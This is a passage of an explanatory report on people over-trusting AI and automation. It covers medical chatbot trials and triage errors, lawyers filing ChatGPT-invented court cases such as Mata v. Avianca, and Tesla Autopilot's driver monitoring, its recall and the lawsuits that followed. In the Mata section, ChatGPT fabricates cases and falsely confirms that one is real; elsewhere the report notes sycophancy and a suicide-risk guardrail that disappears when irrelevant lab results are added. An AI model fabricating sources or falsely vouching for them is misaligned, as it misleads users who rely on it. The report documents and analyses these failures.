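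Some trials have been more encouraging. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 patients at an American clinic described their symptoms to Google's AMIE system up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases. Staff watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. But the study had no comparison group, and every patient was due to see a clinician who could correct a mistake.

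Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, tried training the users instead. Their trial in 11 Chinese provinces gave 2,113 people a medical chatbot, and half of them first received video lessons of up to 30 seconds each on how to use it. People who had the lessons wrote more and scored higher for awareness of their health needs (2.95 against 2.34 on a five-point scale). The gain was twice as large among people aged 40 and over as among younger people. Because everyone had the chatbot, the trial supports the lessons but does not show that people were better off with the chatbot than without it.

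Professional training does not guarantee a benefit either. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that in 16 Kenyan clinics, clinicians with a language model's help did not have significantly fewer treatment failures than those without it.

### How many emergencies does ChatGPT Health miss?

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the chatbot judges urgency, using 60 written cases in 16 variations each. In 52 per cent of its responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once.

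That figure comes from only four cases of two conditions, severe asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses. It seems to do badly when the danger lies in how a condition is likely to develop, which is a narrower weakness than the headline figure suggests.

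The test also required a single letter from A to D and forbade clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six newer general models. On the four emergencies, the models recommended too little urgency in 17 per cent of responses in the original format, and in 50 per cent when they answered patient-style messages in their own words. All the free-text errors were recommendations to see a doctor the same day, and many answers told the patient to go to hospital if certain signs appeared.

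So the rate depends heavily on how researchers ask and score the question, and 52 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the share of emergencies that chatbots miss. But the conditional answers are not clearly safe. An asthmatic who reads that he should go to hospital if he can't finish a sentence has to check this and act on it while short of breath. The Oxford participants did badly at choosing correctly from a chatbot's advice, and a test without people cannot measure whether he would manage it.

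Ramaswamy and colleagues found a clearer fault in a guardrail. In one case, a 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis banner for all 16 variations of this message. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide, the banner did not appear for any of the variations.

### Ask first, then give one recommendation

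The easiest improvement is to have the chatbot ask for missing facts before it gives advice. When Hua and colleagues added a short instruction to do this, the number of conversations that opened with home-care advice fell from 9 in 12 to none. But the model may still not ask the right questions. For a vomiting patient who turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped his insulin, only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. A fixed list of essential questions would be more dependable, and Breda and colleagues' results suggest it would not reduce accuracy much. The chatbot should still list the emergency signs immediately, because someone with crushing chest pain should not have to answer questions first.

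Once it has the facts, the chatbot should give one clear recommendation that says where to go and how soon. When Hua and colleagues told ChatGPT in July 2026 that they were vomiting and suspected food poisoning, it gave possible causes, then advice on fluids and bland food, then reasons to seek urgent care. It asked about major medical conditions only at the end. A sick person may stop reading before reaching the advice on urgent care. Putting the urgency first would be easy. It is also sensible because the Oxford participants had trouble choosing among suggestions, although Bean and colleagues did not test this change.

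A single recommendation also has to be right. A chatbot can avoid missing emergencies by sending everyone to hospital, so developers need to report how often it recommends too much care as well as too little. ChatGPT Health recommended more care than necessary in 65 per cent of responses to cases that needed only monitoring at home, mostly by suggesting a doctor's appointment.

The last measure is to test with real users before release. In the press release *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) compare such testing to clinical trials for new medicines. One difficulty with the comparison is speed. Their results appeared 16 months after they finished collecting data, and by then OpenAI had replaced the model. Outside researchers will often publish too late, but a company can test a model before releasing it.

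Such a trial need not be slow or expensive. The Oxford team collected its data in less than eight weeks and paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, not counting the doctors' and researchers' time. If a product did well with volunteers, the company could move on to patients who already have an appointment, with staff watching, as in the AMIE study. It should then record what the patients did. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the research, found that studies of how people respond to chatbots' advice on symptoms relied largely on participants' stated intentions.

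A company could withhold a product it advertises for health until the product passed such a trial, though it could hardly withhold a general chatbot until it had passed one for every subject people might raise. A reasonable minimum would be that people using the product choose the right action more often than people using a search engine. None of the three chatbots in the Oxford trial met that standard.

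## Lawyers who filed invented court cases

Lawyers are better placed to check a chatbot's answers than the volunteers in the Oxford trial were. They are trained to find court decisions, and a judge can punish them for citing one that doesn't exist. Many have still filed arguments that cite cases a chatbot made up. The best-known example is Mata v. Avianca, in which a New York federal court imposed sanctions in June 2023.

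### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had suspended the deadline. Schwartz had practised only in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was a kind of "super search engine".

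In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) described what Schwartz typed into ChatGPT. Schwartz first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and it gave general statements without naming any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and each time ChatGPT produced names, citations and summaries.

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing, under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for style and had not opened any of the cited cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of them. The court could not find them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz had searched for one of the cases, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, and had not found it. He told the court he had thought such cases might be unpublished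 or hard to access. The two lawyers then handed in excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

Reading the first pages of *Varghese* would have shown that the case was invented. The supposed opinion begins with a widow's claim over the death of George Varghese and then turns to Anish Varghese, who missed a flight because of overbooking.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real. It answered that the case existed and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases. His first statement to the court implied that this answer had misled him. In a later statement, he said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the case was fake.

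Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He did not object to lawyers using AI. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem in March or April, so the penalty was largely for what they did after Avianca's warning.

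Castel attached the text of Varghese to his order, with a do-not-cite watermark. Westlaw and Lexis loaded that text into their databases, with links from its citations to other fake cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The companies removed it within days.

### How a model writes a citation to a case that does not exist

ChatGPT cited Varghese as 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), which stands for volume 925, page 1339 of the Federal Reporter's third series, and a 2019 decision by the Eleventh Circuit appeals court. A language model writes a citation piece by piece, choosing each piece from those likely to follow the text so far. From the huge number of citations in its training text, it learns the format very well, including which volumes go with which years. Any one case may appear there only a few times, so the model learns much less about which numbers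 belong to which name. It can still fill every slot plausibly, and unless the product adds a search, nothing in the process looks the case up.

Schwartz's requests made invented cases more likely. In the training text, a request for supporting cases is usually followed by cases, so the model was unlikely to answer that there were none. Sycophancy may have the same effect, because a user is likely to prefer a list of cases to an empty answer.

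The finished citation was partly true. Two of the three judges named in Varghese sit on the Eleventh Circuit, and the third on another appeals court. Page 1339 of volume 925 is also real, but it is part of J.D. v. Azar, which has nothing to do with airlines. Law reports consist almost entirely of cases, so an invented page number will usually fall within a real case. Someone checking a citation therefore has to compare the name as well as the number.

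Verifying a case requires a source that the model did not write. Asking ChatGPT to confirm that Varghese was real did not provide one, because the answer came from the same model with the same gap in its knowledge. If the conversation already contained a detailed account of Varghese, that may also have made a "yes" more likely.

### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has collected such cases since April 2025. *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if it discusses the use of AI more than in passing and the court finds or implies that a party relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin makes some exceptions, which he calls judgement calls, where nobody confirmed the use of AI. An entry may record only a warning.

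The list held 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). But the number of new cases may have started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

Some of that fall may only reflect delays in adding decisions to the database. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. But the database held 719 cases in January, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026). Charlotin has therefore probably added many older decisions since then, so the third-quarter figure may also rise.

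Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 American entries. Of these, 885 (59 per cent) involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Lawyers and people who represent themselves need different remedies. A tenant fighting an eviction alone may have no access to a paid legal database and no way to judge the AI's answer, much like the Oxford participants. A lawyer has a professional duty to check the answer and usually has the means to do it.

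Like the collection of reported incidents involving children, the database cannot give an error rate. An invented case enters it only if somebody notices it, a judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision, and nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. The count also depends on how hard judges look for invented cases and whether they remark on them, so it can change even if lawyers are as careful as before.

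Measuring how often lawyers cite invented cases would require checking every filing, or a random sample, whether or not anyone has complained. Courts have no comparable audit, but researchers led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University have done one for science. They compared 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers with publication records. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) reports that the share of papers with a suspect reference rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 23 per 10,000 in early 2026. Two experts reviewed 400 of the suspect references and confirmed that about 86 per cent were fictitious. The audit covered only references with a digital identifier and could not establish how many of the fictitious ones came from AI.

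### Why trained people do not check

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice over other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulator, some of them with a computer that pointed out events needing a response. Students with the computer missed roughly two in five of the events it failed to point out, while students without it missed almost none of them. Many who had the computer also followed its wrong recommendations, although accurate instruments in front of them showed otherwise. Schwartz did something similar when he could not find Varghese and blamed the database.

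Fluent writing adds to the problem. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated how likely a model's answers were to be right, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. A long fake opinion with judges, dates and a docket number can give a lawyer the same false confidence.

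Errors can also be too rare for a casual check to find. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1 got 6.57 per cent of them wrong. If errors at that rate were independent, a brief with ten citations would contain at least one about half the time:

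1 − 0.9343¹⁰ ≈ 0.49.

A lawyer who checked only three citations would find no errors about 82 per cent of the time, and might then trust the rest. In practice, the errors probably cluster around obscure questions, where lawyers most want help.

Checking also takes time, which small firms are short of. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90 per cent of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. She attributes this partly to heavy caseloads and too little support. The figure is also high because many American firms are small, and large firms may catch more errors before filing. Cost does not fully explain *Mata*, since Schwartz admitted he knew of free websites where he could look up a citation.

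Experiments suggest two ways to reduce overreliance, though neither was tested on lawyers facing a filing deadline. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging answers when the wording reflected how confident the model was. This helps less if the model is confident about a case it has invented. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried forcing people to think, for instance by making them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. Participants choosing healthier ingredients for meals followed wrong suggestions less often under these designs than when they got a suggestion with an explanation. They also gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so a company that wants satisfied customers has a reason not to use them.

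### Warnings, certificates and fines

Publicity was the first remedy, and it did not work well. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), the programmer Willison recalled hoping in 2023 that the Mata story would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. The American Bar Association formally warned lawyers in July 2024, and dozens more cases had followed by October 2025. Meanwhile, sellers of legal software were sending the opposite message. Charlotin compared their past and present advertising and found that most had exaggerated their products' ability to prevent invented material before backing down, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

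Some courts now make lawyers certify their citations. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a rule on certifying AI use but decided against it. A good argument for its decision is that a lawyer who signs a federal filing already certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry into the law, and LoDuca signed without making any. A second certification might remind an honest lawyer to check, but it is just as easy to sign without checking.

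A rule requiring lawyers to show the case itself would be harder to satisfy out of habit. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes Shay Elbaum's proposal that anyone who cites an unpublished case should attach a copy. LoDuca and Schwartz responded to a similar order with fake excerpts, so a link to the case in a public database, when available, would be safer than a copy.

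The largest penalties have grown. Lawyers in one Oregon case, Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, had to pay about $110,000, mostly for the other side's legal costs, and the court dismissed their clients' claims. An Alabama federal court suspended another lawyer for three months. But the median amount in Vaquill's count was $3,000, less than in Mata. Judges have repeatedly said they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had admitted the mistake at once, which gives lawyers a reason to admit mistakes but not necessarily to check citations before filing.

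Cases rose along with these penalties. Federal courts dealt with 367 in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. Far more lawyers were also using AI, so there might have been even more cases without the fines. But being caught doesn't always make lawyers careful. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation who cited fake cases in a brief, then cited more fake cases in their correction. Fines also do little to deter people representing themselves, who may not know that a chatbot can invent a case.

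### Searching real cases before writing

Legal research products use retrieval to try to prevent invented cases. The software searches a database for relevant decisions and passes extracts to the model, which uses them to write an answer. This should make wholly invented cases much rarer, because the model has real ones to cite.

Products of this kind still make other mistakes. The search may return a decision that a higher court has overturned, or the model may misread a relevant decision. Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that leading products gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of test questions. Those figures are shares of answers, so they are not comparable with the 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1, which is a share of citations. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a product from Westlaw's owner, and warned that the risk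 remains with tools from trusted suppliers.

A newer test by Harvey, another legal AI company, looked at whole briefs. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points their client had no need to give up. Such errors are harder to notice than a case that does not exist. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 errors from American cases, of which 53 per cent were invented citations, 26 per cent were misdescriptions of real cases and 20 per cent were false quotations. Courts probably miss the last two kinds more often, because finding them means reading the case.

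Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the fall in cases during 2026. Evidence from science partly supports him. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, in which the newest models almost never invented a source. But in a test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 did significantly worse on legal citations than some earlier free models. The two results cover different subjects and models. People who cannot afford a lawyer probably use free models.

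### Checking every citation automatically

Looking up a citation is routine, and software can do it for every case in a brief. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers a free tool that looks up one citation at a time and a service for developers that checks all the citations in a document against more than 18 million on record. A citation the service cannot find may still be real, because no free database is complete.

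Liu and colleagues tested how many more errors an AI checker could catch. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used chatbots, and inserted five kinds of error. They added 300 items from an earlier set of AI-written statements about cases. When GPT-5 could search legal databases and the web, it caught 82.8 per cent of the errors overall, nearly 20 percentage points more than when it could not.

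| Error in the citation | Share GPT-5 caught when it could search |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The number belongs to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the point | 84.0% |
| The quotation is not word for word | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The result for page numbers was poor because free databases often leave out the official page breaks. The checker also found more than ten genuine slips that the original lawyers had missed, including a volume number of 216 that should have been 276.

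These are the best results for any of the remedies, but they come from a test set in which the researchers planted most of the errors. They also measure only how many errors the checker caught, not how many sound citations it wrongly flagged. A lawyer still has to read the case to decide whether it supports the argument, and people could also rely too much on checking software if they took a clean result as proof that the brief was sound.

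No one has yet shown that such checking reduces the number of false citations that reach a judge. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen documents at or before filing. To test this, a court system could screen briefs in half of its courthouses, return any that cite untraceable cases, and later audit a sample of briefs from both halves. Unlike a warning, the check would run even when the person filing was tired, hurried or unaware of the risk. It would also help people without lawyers if returned briefs came with a notice explaining how to find a real case.

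Judges could use the same check on their own orders. In Mississippi, a federal judge's clerk used AI to draft a temporary order that cited an invented appeal decision and statements from invented people. The judge called the errors clerical. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit took the case away from him, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). An automatic lookup would probably have caught the fake decision before the court published the order, but a person would still have had to check the witnesses.

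## Drivers who stopped watching the road: Tesla Autopilot

A driver who trusts a car's steering too much may have a few seconds to catch a mistake, while a lawyer who trusts a chatbot too much usually has days before he files. By the end of 2023, about two million cars in the United States had Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs a driver to watch the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers appeared to have misused Autopilot in foreseeable ways. Tesla's instructions forbade that misuse, so the argument is mostly about how much a company must do to make drivers follow them.

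### What Autopilot leaves to the driver

Autopilot combines two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows down for the vehicle in front. Autosteer detects lane markings and nearby vehicles and keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot is Level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale set by SAE, an engineering body, which means the car can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. Tesla's more expensive package, Full Self-Driving, also handles city streets and turns but still needs a driver to supervise it.

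Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) says the driver is the operator of the vehicle and must always keep their attention and hands on the task and intervene when necessary. So the driver's remaining job is to notice the occasional hazard the software will not handle.

People are bad at keeping watch for long periods. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report when it made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. A driver who is steering has to look at the road to stay on it. Autosteer does the steering, so the driver only has to watch. Greater reliability can make the problem worse, because a system that makes a mistake every mile keeps its driver alert, while one that goes thousands of miles without a mistake lets him look away many times without harm.

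The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied this change with MIT. Ten drivers used a Volvo with a similar system for four weeks. By the end, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone, as they were at the start. The sample was small, but the increase is consistent with how automation bias affects office workers.

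### The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

The name "Autopilot" may affect how much drivers trust the system before they have used it. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) argues that the name suggests the driver is not in control, while other carmakers generally choose words such as "assist" or "team". A 2019 IIHS survey gave about 2,000 drivers only the names of five systems. For "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33 per cent for any other name. Most respondents had never driven a Tesla, so the survey shows what a buyer might expect. An owner could learn better from the manual or the car's alerts.

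Tesla's publicity could also undo that learning. Krisher reports in *US agency says Tesla’s public statements imply that its vehicles can drive* that NHTSA asked the company in May 2024 to "revisit its communications" because its public statements, contrary to its manuals, implied that the cars drive themselves. Since CEN and CENELEC count advertising as evidence of intended use, Tesla cannot easily rely on the manuals alone.

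In December 2025, a California administrative judge ruled that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and unlawful, and recommended suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. Electrek (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to stop using the name. In February 2026 the department said that Tesla had complied. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla had also changed its use of "Full Self-Driving" to make clear when the driver must supervise.

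Tesla went further than the ruling required. Since 23 January 2026, Basic Autopilot has no longer been standard on its new cars in the United States and Canada, according to electrive's *Autopilot debate* (2026). Existing owners keep the software, and it remains standard in Europe, according to Auto Connected Car News' *RIP Telsa AutoPilot* (2026). Leaving Autosteer out of the basic car removes the hazard for buyers who do without it, but it gives those who still want the car to steer a reason to choose Full Self-Driving, which has more features and a name that implies greater capability.

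### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after eleven incidents in which Teslas with Autosteer engaged encountered stationary emergency vehicles. By June 2022, its investigators had noticed that many of the drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did nothing to avoid the crash. Where video existed, the emergency vehicle should have been visible for eight seconds on average, according to Fortune (2022).

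NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024. Its closing document, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. Investigators set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. They sorted the other 467 into three groups.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
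| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car left the road on a wet or otherwise slippery surface | 145 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident and the car left the road | 111 |

The first group includes all 13 fatal crashes that investigators tied to foreseeable misuse. These crashes killed 14 people. Thirteen is a minimum, because investigators had too little information to judge another four fatal crashes. The 489 crashes they set aside also include 75, one of them fatal, that involved a test version of Full Self-Driving, so the main figures concern the simpler system.

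The investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten in 19. A car travelling at 62 mph covers about 140 metres in five seconds, which is usually enough to stop on a dry road. The investigators could reconstruct the driver's response in 135 incidents, and 82 per cent of those drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. One of the fatal crashes happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway.

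Like the database of invented court cases, this collection of crashes does not include a rate, and it cannot show that Autopilot causes more crashes than it prevents. But the drivers who crashed had passed Tesla's own test of attention, which is strong evidence that the test was inadequate. The regulator called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a "weak driver engagement system" with software that put few limits on its use.

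### How a car checks its driver

For years Tesla checked whether drivers were paying attention mainly by measuring torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. If a sensor in the steering column detects too little torque for long enough, the car displays a message asking for a hand on the wheel. The method is cheap and works in the dark, but it doesn't measure whether the driver is watching the road. A driver can read a phone in his lap with one hand on the wheel, and some owners have hung weights on the wheel to imitate a hand. An attentive driver whose hands rest evenly on both sides may apply no net torque and get an unnecessary warning.

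Too much force on the steering wheel cancels Autosteer. On many cars the cruise control then stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody was steering. NHTSA examined 55 crashes of this kind in detail, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. Other carmakers' systems that the agency tested paused lane-keeping while the driver steered and then resumed it. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched off, which could discourage people from steering at all.

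A cabin camera comes closer to measuring attention. Software finds the driver's face and estimates where the head is pointing and, if the image is good enough, where the eyes are looking, so it can catch a driver who looks down at a phone with a hand on the wheel. Sunglasses, poor light or a covered lens can stop this from working, and even a good camera cannot detect whether a driver facing the road is thinking about it. Older Teslas have no cabin camera.

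When the car detects inattention, its alerts usually escalate from a message on the screen to flashing and sound, and finally to a demand that the driver take over. A lockout penalizes drivers who ignore these alerts. When NHTSA closed an earlier Autopilot investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, it noted that Tesla had already added a "strike out" rule, under which a driver who ignored the alerts lost Autopilot for the rest of the drive. The 2024 findings suggest that the agency had expected too much of that rule. It applies only after a driver ignores alerts, and many of those who crashed had been putting enough force on the steering wheel to register on the torque sensor.

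A maker can also limit where the system works. Tesla designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which have no crossings, traffic lights or pedestrians, but drivers could engage it on other roads. General Motors restricts its hands-free system, Super Cruise, to roads the company has mapped. In safety engineering, this kind of restriction counts as a guard, while an alert is still a warning, though a better-timed one. The restriction is somewhat less convenient for customers, but it leaves much less to the driver's judgement.

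In March 2024 the IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial-automation systems on how they monitored the driver's eyes and hands, how their alerts escalated, and whether they let the driver share the steering. It rated 11 as poor, including both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, two as marginal and one, from Lexus, as acceptable. NHTSA could still call Tesla an outlier because it objected to the combination of weak monitoring and a system that offers more, and weak monitoring does less harm in a system that offers less. The ratings are based on design, not on crash counts.

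### Drivers learn what the reminders require

Another IIHS study, from 2024, followed 14 people as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used Autopilot before. They drove just over 12,000 miles with the system on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. About half of these came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was apparently not moving it enough.

The reminders worked in that drivers soon responded to them faster, and warnings escalated much less often after the first week. But as the drivers learned the pattern and how much inattention the system allowed, they also looked away, took their hands off the wheel and did other things more often in the seconds around a reminder.

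The study shows why a company should not count quick responses to alerts as proof of attention. It did not measure crashes, and we cannot infer how two million owners behave from fourteen volunteers who knew researchers were recording them. A better measure of attention would be how quickly drivers notice something unexpected on the road between alerts. Researchers could test this safely on a closed track with drivers who have already used the system for some months.

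### The recall and the doubts about it

Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but in December 2023 it agreed to a recall and conceded that the system's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla with Autosteer in the United States, and Tesla sent the remedy as an over-the-air software update. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 cars, or almost 99 per cent, had received it by January 2026.

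NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists five changes:

- An optional setting turns Autopilot on with a single pull of the stalk, and an accidental steering override then cancels the cruise control as well as Autosteer.
- Off the highway, the car demands more attention as it approaches traffic lights and other controls.
- Monitoring is stricter just after the driver turns Autopilot on.
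- A driver loses Autopilot for a week after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, the alerts are larger and appear higher on the screen.

Only the suspension gives a persistently careless driver a new reason to change, and it comes slowly. Autopilot disengages after three "strikes" for inattention, so if the count restarts each time, a driver would collect at least nine strikes before losing Autopilot for a week. The first change addresses the accidental overrides that preceded 111 crashes, but it was not the default on cars that received the update, and NHTSA found that a driver could change the setting while driving. Stricter checks off the highway are also a much weaker safeguard than blocking Autopilot there.

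On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, none with reported injuries. Nine were frontal, six were on slippery roads and five followed accidental overrides, so all three types of crash had continued after the update. At its research centre, the agency covered the cabin camera and could not find any difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Tesla had also altered the new checks on drivers who had just turned Autopilot on, and had issued separate updates for crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes. NHTSA thought these separate updates might have belonged in the recall. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

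Twenty crashes are weaker evidence than this criticism implies, because no remedy would have stopped every crash and a count means little without the number of miles driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot in use, split between cars with and without the update, and for the number of warnings, strikes and suspensions. That would allow a fairly good comparison, especially since Tesla sent out the update in stages. Tesla answered in July 2024 but asked the agency to treat the whole response as confidential, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) confirms that no public version exists.

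The query's current status is unclear. Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) counted five open federal investigations of Tesla in April 2026, and this one does not seem to be among them, though the list may be incomplete. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result. More than two years after the query began, the public has no good evidence that the largest attempt so far to harden Autopilot reduced crashes.

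### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured.

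McGee admitted that he had not been watching the road. He told the jury that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected it to brake for an obstacle. Tesla replied that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The accelerator point is serious, because a driver who presses the pedal is giving the car an instruction. But dropping a phone is among the most predictable driver errors, and the crash happened at an intersection, while Autosteer was designed for highways without intersections.

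In August 2025 the jury put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the damages against Tesla as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums are Tesla's 33 per cent share of about $129 million in total compensation. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

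Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict, partly because the jury had heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. She refused in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). I think she was right not to exclude Musk's claims, because a jury can hardly decide whether a company misled a driver without hearing what its chief executive had told the public.

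The case is before the Eleventh Circuit appeals court, which had not ruled by mid-November 2026. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists a brief by business groups arguing that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The reduced punitive award would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation.

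A lawyer for the Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But a driver can bear most of the blame for one crash while the company deserves punishment for how it sold the system to everyone. Whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to justify $200 million is a separate and harder question, and there it should count somewhat in Tesla's favor that NHTSA had closed its 2017 investigation without finding a defect.

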